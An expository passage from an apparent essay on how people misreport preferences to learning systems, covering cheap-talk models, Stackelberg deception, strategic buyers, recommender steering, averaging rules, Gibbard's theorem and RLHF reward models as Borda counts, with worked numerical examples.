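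One is the channel's limited capacity. In their example, a patient's pain can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but she reports it on a ten-point scale. Each answer covers a tenth of the range, so if she answers honestly, the model's average squared error is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. This is a nineteenth of the error in the heating example, where the tenant could use any words she liked. Here a finer scale would help, and a photograph of an inflamed joint might too, but the model's internal summary of the evidence can also lose detail.

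The other source of error is a restriction on what the model may output. Mguni and colleagues imagine a medical system that estimates the chance that a case is urgent, with a safety rule that caps the figure it can report. If the true chance is 90 per cent and the cap is 60, the system will report 60 even if it has calculated the chance correctly. Better communication cannot reduce this error, but the cap could give someone a motive to misreport. If it applies only to certain kinds of case, a doctor who knows which ones may describe her patient differently to avoid it.

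A developer who sees vague reports therefore needs to know why they are vague. More expressive forms of feedback will help honest people who can't put their preferences into words, but they will do little to get precise answers from people who expect such answers to count against them.

### How well the model fits AI systems

In the example, the tenant and the system both know b. But users of a commercial service rarely know what it optimises, and the people in Cen and colleagues' music experiment changed their behaviour in response to a false description of the algorithm. The operator may know just as little about its users. If some exaggerate by half a degree and others by three, the system cannot tell how much to discount a given report.

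The model also allows only one message, but more conversation can help. Wolitzky describes an example by Krishna and Morgan with b = 1/10, where a single message supports two intervals. The person first says whether x is above 1/5. A public lottery then continues the conversation with probability 5/9. If it continues and x is above 1/5, she says whether x is above 2/5. Someone near 1/5 now takes a risk by claiming to be higher, because the conversation may end there and leave her with an action of 0.6, far above what she wants. That risk deters her from exaggerating at a cut where she otherwise would. The system's loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, but Goltsman and colleagues later showed that even a trusted go-between could not do better at this bias.

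Free talk is more promising when preferences have several dimensions. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, also in Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two products and a customer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not mind which product the customer buys, so her praise for either one on its own is uninformative. But she can credibly say which is better, since she gains nothing by lying about it. Her advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds, and the customer is better off too.

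By the same reasoning, a viewer who would exaggerate how much she likes comedy might still say truthfully which of two comedies she prefers. This favours the comparisons used in RLHF, but only where the conflict of interest gives people no reason to misreport their ranking. Comparisons would not help with the viewer who hides her taste for gossip, because the feed would exploit the ranking itself. Wolitzky also doubts how robust such equilibria are. They depend on the seller being completely indifferent, and a slightly higher margin on one product could decide which one she recommends.

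The formula for N is a special case, even among models with known preferences and a single message. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with finitely many states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. It proves that even deciding whether any equilibrium leaves the receiver better off than babbling does is NP-hard, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP. It also gives efficient ways to compute the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions or the number of states is fixed. A developer with a realistic problem is unlikely to be able to calculate how much honest talk to expect.

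### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the model in laboratory experiments where people played an informed sender and a receiver. Senders transmitted less information when the two sides' preferences were further apart, which was Crawford and Sobel's main prediction. But their messages consistently revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Average payoffs were still very close to the model's prediction.

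Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated an earlier experiment with five possible states and found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. In a simplified version with three states, people came closer to equilibrium. Some of the extra honesty in the five-state game may have come from the difficulty of working out what to do.

Whether a developer can count on this honesty depends on why people are honest. They may dislike lying, care about the receiver, or have mistaken ideas about how the receiver will react. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. In their main game, a sender sees whether a colour is blue or green, which are equally likely, and sends the message "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver has a safe action that gives both players 50. If the colour is blue and the receiver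 acts on blue, each gets 80. If it is green and the receiver acts on green, the receiver gets 80 but the sender gets only 10. A sender who sees green would get 30 instead of 10 by passing it off as blue, so the receiver can't trust the message "Blue". In the only equilibrium outcome, messages convey no information and the receiver always plays safe.

Real senders conveyed information anyway. To find out why, Lafky and colleagues put participants in teams of two and had the partners exchange opinions on how to play, which revealed what they expected of their opponents. Given those expectations, truthful messages were the sender's best choice in the vast majority of cases. For example, someone who sees blue and expects the receiver to believe her should say blue. The expectations seldom matched the equilibrium. Participants' honesty in a separate task, where they reported private information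 to the experimenter with no opponent involved, did little to predict their honesty in the game. Their honesty in the game also didn't depend on whether the round counted towards the opponent's pay, as it should have if they were honest out of kindness.

If honesty depends on expectations, it may disappear as people learn how a system uses their reports. Minozzi and Woon (2016) observed something similar in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*. Two senders, each with private preferences, sent simultaneous messages to one receiver on a scale with many possible values. The senders too revealed more than the theory predicts, by exaggerating consistently. Over time they exaggerated more, and communication broke down. Models of gradual learning or limited foresight explained only part of the pattern. Competition between the senders may have worsened this, so a single user facing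 a single system might stay honest for longer. Still, honest feedback from a product's first users is weak evidence about what its experienced users will report.

People may also let AI assistants report for them. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models mostly announced the true value plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. At a bias of 0.12, they averaged 0.82 on a measure of information that runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full honesty. The best equilibrium at that bias reaches 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many intervals to use, those trained to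 reason before answering named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. An assistant with that ability could report quite differently if its developer or user asked it to be strategic.

### Senders who learn by trial and error

A person can learn to exaggerate without working out any of this mathematics, simply by noticing which clicks improve her feed and repeating them. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that learns in this way. Their motivating case is a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts, but the analysis applies to any sender that adapts to its payoffs. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. It usually sends messages with high estimated payoffs and occasionally tries one at random. The receiver always knows how the algorithm currently chooses its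 messages, and takes the best action given the message it receives.

When the sender and receiver have the same interests, this simple process moves away from babbling on its own. With 21 possible states, it achieves at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full honesty. It often falls short of the full benefit because random experiments make the receiver cautious about extreme messages, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

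When the sender has a bias larger than half the gap between states, the process never settles. Calvano and colleagues proved that it could settle only near an equilibrium of the original game, and that it cannot settle near any of them. The intervals that appear stable in theory do not last under continual experimentation.

In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, senders with high values of x all use the same message. At lower values, messages reveal x almost exactly, but each type of sender keeps learning to copy a type slightly above it. Eventually no one sends the message that signaled the lowest values. The receiver then has no reason to associate it with low values and treats it as a sign of an average one, so senders near the middle start using it and the cycle repeats. The researchers compare this to an escalator. On average, it leaves both sides better off than the best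 equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model, because a receiver who keeps track of the changing code can nearly always decode it.

Real systems may not be able to track the sender's current policy, which the receiver in the model knows at every step. A recommender retrained once a month, for example, will interpret today's clicks by last month's habits. Calvano and colleagues expect that a receiver who lags behind would learn less, and that communication might even collapse into babbling, but they have not tested this. The model's result is good news mainly for systems that update faster than their users change their behaviour. The sender also eventually did worse the longer the algorithm took to cut back its early experiments.

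### What changes with commitment

All these losses arise because neither side can bind itself in advance. The tenant would promise to report x exactly, since that would cut her loss from 0.018 to 0.0025, but nothing makes her keep the promise once she is cold. When a sender can commit to a way of reporting, economists call the problem Bayesian persuasion. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested such commitment in the laboratory and found that people responded to it broadly as the theory predicts. But some senders behaved as if they had not noticed the commitment, and they conveyed too little when receivers could not verify messages.

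It is usually more realistic to assume that the operator can bind the system to a rule, since the operator writes the software. In the heating example, the rule that serves the system best, which Wolitzky gives, is to let the person choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b. The tenant can then set the thermostat anywhere up to 25.5 degrees. If her favourite temperature is below that, she gets it and has no reason to ask for anything else. If it is higher, she gets 25.5 and can't raise it by exaggerating.

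The landlord gives up half a degree to most tenants, but he no longer has to guess. The system's average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0023, about a seventh of its loss from the best equilibrium with free talk. The tenant's loss falls to 0.0003. At b = 1/4, where free talk conveys no information, the same kind of rule halves the system's loss. Once b reaches 1/2, the rule is no longer useful, and the landlord does best to fix the temperature at 21 degrees without asking the tenant.

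The rule works because the system does not act on what it learns. When a tenant sets the dial to 20.5, the landlord can infer that 20 would suit him better. The tenant sets it honestly only because she trusts him not to change it. If a software update trims half a degree from every request, tenants will start asking for more, and the landlord will again learn no more than he did from three vague words. Systems that learn from people are especially prone to this, because their developers retrain them on past reports to serve the operator's objective better. To keep the promise not to adjust people's requests, the developer has to build it into the training rule.

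## Can one person gain by acting as if they wanted something else?

The tenant in the heating example gained nothing by exaggerating, because the landlord's system accurately predicted how much she would exaggerate and corrected for it. Many systems make no such correction. They treat behaviour as evidence of what a person wants, then choose whatever best serves their own objective. Someone who understands this may gain a lot by consistently acting as if she had different preferences.

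### A leader that learns from its follower

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. The leader may commit to probabilities, such as showing an ad before 30 per cent of clips. Going first normally helps, because the leader can pick the commitment that leads to the response it likes best. But to do this it must know what the follower wants, and if it learns this from her behaviour, she controls what it learns.

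*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this control can be worth, using an example in which each player has two actions. Its payoffs fit a free video service and a viewer. The service chooses the share x of clips that start with an ad, and earns 1 for each ad the viewer sits through. A clip is worth 1 to the viewer without an ad and 0 with one. She can also close the app and do something else, which is worth α to her. She decides before she knows whether the next clip has an ad, so she stays as long as her expected value from it, 1 − x, is at least α.

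Suppose α is 0.1. If the viewer behaves honestly, the service learns that she will put up with ads on 90 per cent of clips, and shows them at that rate. It gets 0.9 per clip and she gets 0.1, no more than she would get by leaving. Now suppose she closes the app whenever more than 1 per cent of clips have ads, as someone with an α of 0.99 would. The service then does best by showing ads on 1 per cent of clips, which gives it 0.01 per clip and her 0.99. Once the service has settled on this, she no longer has to pretend, because she prefers to stay.

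She should stop short of imitating someone with an α of 1, because the service would then earn nothing whatever it did and would have no reason to prefer showing no ads to showing them on every clip. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can usually avoid such ties with negligible loss. The exceptions are games where two of the leader's actions tie for best against the same response.

The follower can use a computer to work out whom to imitate without much difficulty. For each response she might make, she looks for the leader's commitment that would be best for her, provided that it leaves the leader at least its guaranteed minimum, the most it can secure whatever she does. Each search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and she picks the best result. Birmpas and colleagues prove that she can then construct the payoffs to imitate in polynomial time, meaning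 the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

The guaranteed minimum is the only limit on what she can achieve. In the video example it is zero, because the viewer can always leave. If the service could drop her and earn 0.4 per clip some other way, she could not push its earnings below 0.4. She would do best to tolerate ads on 40 per cent of clips, which would give her 0.6.

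A leader cannot reliably catch a deceptive follower by checking whether her behaviour makes sense. The crudest deception is to answer every unwelcome commitment in the way that hurts the leader most, a pattern that may not fit any real preferences. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about every outcome that such threats achieve by imitating an ordinary set of payoffs instead. They leave open how a leader should defend itself in general, though a leader that anticipates imitation can do better by fixing in advance how it will treat each apparent preference.

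A follower can manipulate a leader even if the leader never asks about her preferences. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader that tries actions and keeps those that give it high payoffs. If the follower sticks to a fixed pattern of responses, the leader will eventually find the best action against that pattern. A follower who knows the leader's payoffs can therefore choose a pattern that leads it to the action she wants.

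Real viewers seldom know a company's payoffs so precisely. Pretending also lowers the viewer's own payoff while the service is still learning. When it tries ads on half of the clips, she closes the app and gets 0.1 instead of the 0.5 she could have had by staying. Whether she gains overall depends on how long she has to keep pretending and how much she cares about what comes afterwards.

### Buyers who refuse a good price

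Economists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off most closely in repeated sales. Suppose an advertiser values an advertising slot at 0.8 and the seller asks 0.6. If she buys, she gains 0.2 and can expect the same price next time. If she refuses, the seller's algorithm treats the refusal as a sign that the price was too high and lowers it to 0.5 from then on. She gives up 0.2 now and gains an extra 0.1 in every later round. She comes out ahead by refusing if she values a gain in each round more than two-thirds as much as the same gain one round earlier.

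*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) draws this problem from online ad exchanges, where many auctions attract only one bidder. The seller's minimum price then works as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the same advertiser may face thousands of such offers a day. The paper cites evidence from Edelman and Ostrovsky that bidders for search advertising behaved strategically, which reduced the seller's revenue.

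Regret, the usual measure of a learning algorithm's performance, doesn't show how much revenue a seller loses when a buyer acts strategically. It is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what the best fixed price would have earned, given how the buyer behaved. If a buyer refuses every price above one cent, the best fixed price is one cent, so an algorithm that ends up charging one cent has low regret and almost no revenue. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

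Amin and colleagues measure the buyer's patience by adding up the weights she gives to all the rounds. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the sum approaches 100 as the game gets longer. If she is completely patient, the sum equals the number of rounds. They prove that for any pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least a twelfth of this sum. In a game of 12,000 rounds, with values between 0 and 1, the seller could lose at least 1,000 to a completely patient buyer. The bound for a buyer who discounts by 1 per cent a round is only about 8.

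The proof relies on the seller announcing the algorithm in advance. The buyer can then work out which prices she would see if she behaved like a buyer with any other value, and choose the behaviour that suits her best. For her, the whole sequence of sales is a single choice from a fixed menu, so the seller gains nothing from having many rounds to learn from.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) states a related result, the No Learning Theorem, for a seller who knows how buyers' values are distributed but not this buyer's value. Against a strategic buyer, the seller can do no better than post the best one-off price in every round. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that price is ½. The first sale tells the seller that the buyer's value is at least ½, but a seller known for raising the price after a sale would make fewer first sales. As with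 the landlord who lets the tenant set the dial, the buyer behaves honestly only if the seller doesn't act on what that behaviour reveals.

An impatient buyer is much easier to learn from. In one algorithm that Amin and colleagues analyse, the price starts at 1, falls after every refusal and stays the same after every purchase. In a game of 10,000 rounds, each refusal would lower it by about 1 per cent. A buyer whose weights add up to 5 would hold out only until the price was about 4 per cent below her value, because another small discount would not make up for missing another purchase. The seller's average loss per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, provided that the sum of the buyer's weights is much smaller than the square root of the number of rounds.

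Later work has further reduced the seller's loss when the buyer has a fixed value and discounts the future. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that if an algorithm only ever lowers the price, the loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, T. It also gives a different algorithm that deters false refusals and comes within a factor of about log T of the lower bound. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) reduces the growth to log log T, which rises only from about 2.6 to 3.0 as T goes from a million to a billion. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) reports that the loss need not grow with T at all if the seller offers a menu of options instead of a single price. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) extends the analysis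 to several returning buyers, with an algorithm whose guarantee holds in every equilibrium among them.

If the buyer's value varies from one slot to the next, the seller has to experiment for longer. Amin and colleagues propose trying every price for a while and then charging the one that earned most. The long trial improves the seller's estimates and discourages lying, because a buyer who lies has to turn down many good offers before she sees any benefit. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a version with random prices, in which a buyer who greatly understates her value must refuse many profitable offers.

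Sellers can also wait before using new data, which works because a later reward is worth less to the buyer. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes that research on auctions often relies on such delays. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) doubt that delays would stop ordinary platform users from acting strategically because, in their view, users think about how a platform will use their data but give little thought to when. If so, users resemble the patient buyer, and the encouraging results for impatient buyers don't apply to them.

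### Refusing what is tempting

The viewer and the buyer pretend in order to get a better deal from a company. A person may also pretend because the system keeps giving her something that is bad for her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies users who turn down tempting content to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. The user is now the leader. She settles into a habit of accepting or refusing each kind of content, and the algorithm responds to it. Shirali argues that this order is realistic because platforms see enough behaviour to work out users' habits.

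In the model, the deliberate part of a person's mind decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive part decides how long she continues. One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that once she starts listening, she continues for an hour on average with the singer and 20 minutes with calm music. A session of calm music is worth 4 to her, and one with the singer is worth 3. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more listening time by offering only the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, she has to refuse the singer more than two times in three, which brings the singer's expected listening time per offer below 20 minutes.

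If enough users share her preference and refuse the singer, the algorithm will start with calm music, and she gives up nothing. If most users want the singer, it will start with the singer, and she has to refuse to show that she is different. Refusing costs her 3 now, and brings her 4 instead of 3 from then on. Shirali describes her foresight by an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the present one. She will refuse only if her horizon is longer than

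r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is her reward from the content she wants and r(a) is her reward from the tempting content. In the example, this critical horizon is 4/(4 − 3), or four recommendations. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time and ends up serving the algorithm's objective, even though she moves first.

If calm music were worth only 3.1 to her, the critical horizon would be 31 recommendations. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the better content is only slightly better, which is also when a bad recommendation harms the user least.

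Shirali then gives the user a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. Without the button, she has to refuse the singer outright to make her preference clear. With it, the click makes her preference clear, so she can accept the singer just under a third of the time and still keep the singer unprofitable. The critical horizon becomes

[r(b) − (k·r(a) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a))

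where c is the cost of the click and k is the listening time for calm music divided by the time for the singer, in this case one-third. With a cost of 0.1, the horizon falls from 4 recommendations to 3.1.

Shirali calls the reduction significant, but under the formula the horizon can never shrink by more than the fraction k. If the singer held her attention for ten times as long as calm music, the click would shorten the horizon by less than 10 per cent. The button therefore helps least against the most tempting content. It helps more when clicking is less of a burden, because it works by letting her signal what she wants without giving up all the listening.

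The same conflict can arise with a chatbot whose maker charges for each call. In Shirali's example, an engineer wants a quick answer, but the maker earns more from long conversations. The model assumes that users know what is good for them. Someone who hasn't noticed that the singer ruins her concentration will not refuse the songs, however patient she is. The model also assumes that the algorithm has information about users' habits, and Shirali did not test the model on real users.

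### Acting more like one's own group

People may distort their behaviour even if the platform's goal is exactly the same as theirs. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a new user who samples content during a trial period and a platform that then recommends one kind of content based on what she consumed. Both receive the same payoff, but the platform takes her behaviour in the trial at face value, and she knows this.

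Suppose a film service has a majority group and a minority group, and both like 90 per cent of mainstream films. The majority also likes action films. The minority dislikes those but likes 90 per cent of silent films. If a minority user watches a mainstream film, the service may mistake her for a member of the majority and send her action films from then on. In the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe, majority users watch what they like, but minority users watch no mainstream films during the trial and so lose half of the enjoyment they could have had.

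In the paper's example, minority users also sit through silent films that they dislike. This would gain them nothing under the example's recommendation rule, because they have already identified themselves by avoiding all other films. Some real users do report such behaviour. Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and nearly 60 per cent said that they deliberately curated their feeds. One reported being careful to finish videos in the "correct" category even when they were not interesting.

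In this example, the burden falls on the minority, whose members also make things worse for each other. If they all act out the stereotype, the platform infers that it fits the group and becomes more likely to misclassify a member who watches an ordinary comedy. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the rest of her group behaved honestly. Teaching was harmless in the assistance game because the payoff was shared, but a platform with many users interprets each person's behaviour by comparing it with everyone else's, so one person's exaggeration changes how the platform interprets another's honest behaviour.

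One proposed remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform announces that watching mainstream content will not affect later recommendations. Minority users could then enjoy popular films without the platform treating this as evidence of their tastes. As with the thermostat, the remedy fails if people do not believe the promise.

### What the platform gains and loses

Cen and colleagues look at strategic users from the platform's side. In their main example, a service assumes that every viewer likes horror, comedy or both. Suppose a viewer likes eight in ten horror films and two in ten comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as liking both and divides her feed equally between them, so she clicks on half of what it shows her. If she ignores all comedies, the service classifies her as a horror fan, and she clicks on nearly 80 per cent. The service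 earns money from clicks, so both it and the viewer do better.

The viewer has corrected a mistake that the service makes because its categories are too crude. Cen and colleagues prove that such behaviour never hurts a platform with a fixed algorithm if the platform and the user have the same payoff. The result also holds if the platform gains from every click, while the user gains the same amount if she likes the item and loses that amount if she doesn't.

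But the viewer's clicks reflect her behaviour only under the current algorithm. Suppose she likes somewhat more comedies than before but still ignores them to keep the horror coming. The service considers showing fewer violent films, which would remove most of the horror she enjoys. Her record contains no clicks on comedies, so the service predicts that she would click less and drops the plan. In fact, she would have started clicking on comedies. Cen and colleagues construct a case like this in which the platform expects to lose from the change but would have gained.

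They also prove that such predictions can be about as wrong as possible, even if the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour and changes its algorithm only slightly. This is a worst-case result, which shows that the error occurs for some user preferences and some small change to the algorithm. It does not establish how often the error occurs on real platforms.

Switching to a signal that people don't know about helps only temporarily. A company that distrusts likes may start recording how long people look at each post, but users who find out can change how they scroll, much as participants in Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment changed how they used likes.

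### Exploiting a system or correcting it

The ad-avoiding viewer, the advertiser, the music listener and the horror fan all refuse things they would accept if nobody were learning from them. Their misreports have different effects on social welfare. Each clip is worth 1 in total to the ad-avoiding viewer and the service, so her deception moves 0.89 from the service to her without changing the total. The advertiser who refuses a slot at 0.6 prevents a sale worth 0.8 to the two sides together. The horror fan makes both sides better off. The music listener reduces the platform's engagement, but she gets the music she opened the app for.

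A platform cannot tell from a refusal which of these it faces. Even with perfect information, people could disagree about whether the listener is manipulating the algorithm or correcting an error in its objective, because they could disagree about whether the algorithm should have pursued an hour of distracted listening.

Attempts to make a system harder to steer can therefore backfire. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can earn less after it adds a new model of its users, even one that fits their behaviour better. The horror fan relied on the service misclassifying her as someone who watches only horror. If a new category fits her selective clicks better but gives her a worse feed, she will change her behaviour again and may click less.

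Cen and colleagues would rather remove the reason for steering. They call a platform trustworthy if its algorithm gives users no incentive to strategise and guarantees them some minimum payoff. They suggest letting people choose between algorithms or give direct feedback. A viewer who could ask for horror with an occasional comedy would not need to hide the comedies she likes. The same approach would work for the music listener if the platform were willing to give up 40 minutes of her attention. It would not make the advertiser honest, because she would still want a lower price no matter how well the seller understood her.

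## Why does a system that learns from many people invite exaggeration?

A system that averages people's requests, like the office thermostat, gives people a reason to exaggerate, even when it limits what they can ask for. Suppose three colleagues share an AI assistant that asks each of them how detailed its answers should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Ana's ideal is 2, Ben's is 6 and Chloe's is 7. If all three answer honestly, the assistant uses 5.

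Chloe can do better by reporting 10, which raises the average to 6. Ana can then lower it by reporting 0. The adjustments stop when Ana reports 0, Ben 8 and Chloe 10, and the assistant uses 6. Each person's best reply is three times their ideal minus the other two reports, or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it.

| Person | Ideal | Sum of the other two reports | Report that would give the ideal | Best reply |
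|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 18 | −12 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Chloe | 7 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

Only Ben gets his ideal, and he has to overstate it to get it. A developer can learn very little from the reports about what the three want. Ana would report 0 for any ideal up to 6, and Chloe would report 10 for any ideal from 6 upwards. Three people with ideals of 5.9, 6 and 6.1 would therefore send the same reports, and a developer who took them at face value would wrongly conclude that the three sharply disagree.

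Exaggeration distorts the data more than it worsens the outcome. The distances between the setting and the three ideals add up to 6 if everyone is honest and 5 if everyone is strategic. If large errors bother people disproportionately, so that each person's loss is the square of the distance, the total loss rises from 14 to 17.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging has only one equilibrium outcome and gave a formula for it. With three equally weighted people on this scale, the outcome is the middle one of five numbers: the three ideals, 3⅓ and 6⅔. For very large groups, they found that if honest reports would average 5, strategic reports average between about 3 and 7. Almost everyone reports 0 or 10, so an outcome of 7 requires about 70 per cent of people to want at least 7, and their ideals alone contribute at least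 4.9 to the honest average.

The statistician Francis Galton objected that an average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness", a remark that *Statistical Investigations* quotes in support of the median. When people are strategic, even those with moderate preferences report extreme ones. But an average gives a minority more influence than the median does. If 34 people in 100 want 10 and the rest want 0, the median is 0 and the average is 3.4.

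### One robot, many people

Fickinger and colleagues studied the same conflict in systems that learn from demonstrations. In their multi-principal assistance game, each of N people has a private reward function. Each person first demonstrates what she wants by producing a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The system observes all the trajectories and then acts to maximise social welfare. Each person cares about both the reward she gets while demonstrating and the reward she gets from the system's later actions.

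People who give demonstrations to the same system are playing a game against each other, even if they never meet. The system combines their trajectories, so one person's best demonstration can depend on what the others show it. A developer would like a learning rule that gives each person one best demonstration whatever the others do.

Gibbard's theorem of 1973 shows that few procedures give every participant a choice that is best whatever the others do. If a procedure doesn't use chance and people may have any preferences, it can do this only if one person decides or there are only two possible outcomes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the version for elections. Any voting rule with at least three possible winners either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her ranking. A voter choosing between two candidates can simply support the one she prefers, but with three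 she may do better to abandon a hopeless favourite for her second choice. Whether her favourite is hopeless depends on how others vote.

In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. Such a procedure can remove the incentive to misreport only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets one person choose from a fixed menu or allows only two outcomes.

Fickinger and colleagues apply these theorems by treating each person's trajectory as a ballot and the system's trajectory as the winner. The task has a finite number of states, actions and steps, so it has finitely many trajectories. Gibbard's result then covers every rule for turning people's trajectories into the system's, whatever inference algorithm it uses. A household robot could avoid manipulation by always obeying the same family member, or by having only two possible trajectories.

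The theorem assumes that people can have any preferences. It doesn't apply to the median thermostat, because each colleague has a single favourite temperature. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that this exception helps with real tasks, where preferences can have several peaks. For example, someone may want the robot to vacuum before breakfast or after dinner, but not in between. The theorem also applies only when people care little about the demonstrations themselves, and the same researchers look for a way around it using demonstrations that people do care about.

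### Calculating the best false demonstration

Gibbard's theorem guarantees that someone can sometimes gain by manipulating a rule, but not that they can work out how. Researchers have hoped that working it out would be too hard in practice. Fickinger and colleagues show that it is easy for feature matching, a widely used family of methods.

These methods describe a trajectory by its features, such as the number of minutes a cleaner spends in each room. They model people as choosing trajectories with high rewards more often, and find the reward weights that make the pooled demonstrations most likely. With those weights, the expected features of the system's trajectories equal the average features of the demonstrations. The system therefore averages people's reports, much as the assistant did with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

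The best reply follows the same formula. Let F be the features that a person wants from the system and φⱼ the features of person j's demonstration. She would like to demonstrate

N·F − (the sum of φⱼ over everyone else)

If no real trajectory has those features, she looks for the closest one. Measuring closeness by squared distance makes this a least-squares problem.

Suppose Ana and Ben each clean for an hour to teach a robot how to divide its time. Ana wants 40 minutes in the kitchen and 20 in the hall, but Ben spends his whole hour in the hall. If Ana demonstrates her ideal, the robot will spend 20 minutes in the kitchen. By the formula, she would need to demonstrate 80 minutes in the kitchen and −20 in the hall to get what she wants. The closest she can get is a full hour in the kitchen, and the robot will then spend 30 minutes there.

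Real trajectories must also obey the rules of the environment. For example, a robot can't enter a room without passing through the one next to it. Fickinger and colleagues handle this by calculating how often the person should be in each state at each step. The rules then become linear constraints, and a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.

A test of the method used a simulated grid of five squares by six, with three features and 40 steps. One simulated person had reward weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 for the three features. She did best with the honest trajectory when her partner cared only about the first feature, which she also liked. When her partner cared only about the third, which was worth nothing to her, the solver found a false demonstration that changed the robot's behaviour in her favour, and social welfare was lower than when she was honest.

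This demonstration used two simulated people, so it provides little evidence about how often real people would gain. The strategic person also knew her partner's trajectory exactly. The solver brings the system's features as close as possible to her target, which usually raises her reward but may not maximize it. Still, the calculation took very little time, so its difficulty is unlikely to protect a system from someone who has the necessary information.

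Fickinger et al. compare this kind of exaggeration with the pranks that ruined Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In their account, the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment and sent a great many extreme messages. In the example of the three colleagues, this would be equivalent to reporting 10 and voting repeatedly.

### RLHF as an election

Labelers in RLHF compare answers rather than rate them, so they can't report an extreme score such as 10. They can still exaggerate, because the reward model combines their comparisons in a way that resembles an election.

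A reward model's training data usually include two answers and the labeler's choice between them, but not the labeler's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input. The model gives each answer a score, and its training method assumes that a labeler picks each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the same rule designers use to model mistakes.

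Training fits the scores to everyone's choices together. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another answer. The two orders match because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it received, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked at random and a model that can give any answer any score.

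A Borda count measures how many people prefer an answer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off, and that including the information lowers the welfare of each of them by 1 unit and raises everyone else's by 20. Including it then raises average welfare by 3.2 units, but answers that include it win only 20 per cent of comparisons with answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average welfare from pooled comparisons alone.

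A low-income student can't show in a single comparison how much the grant matters to her, but she can gain influence by lying about other comparisons. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label every pair among four possible answers, A, B, C and D. Ana and Ben rank them A, B, C, D, while Chloe ranks them B, A, C, D. Each answer appears in nine comparisons.

| Answer | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if Chloe puts A last |
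|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, A wins. Chloe wants B to win, and she can make that happen by falsely claiming to prefer C and D, which nobody wants, to A. She still tells the truth about A and B, the only comparison on which the three disagree.

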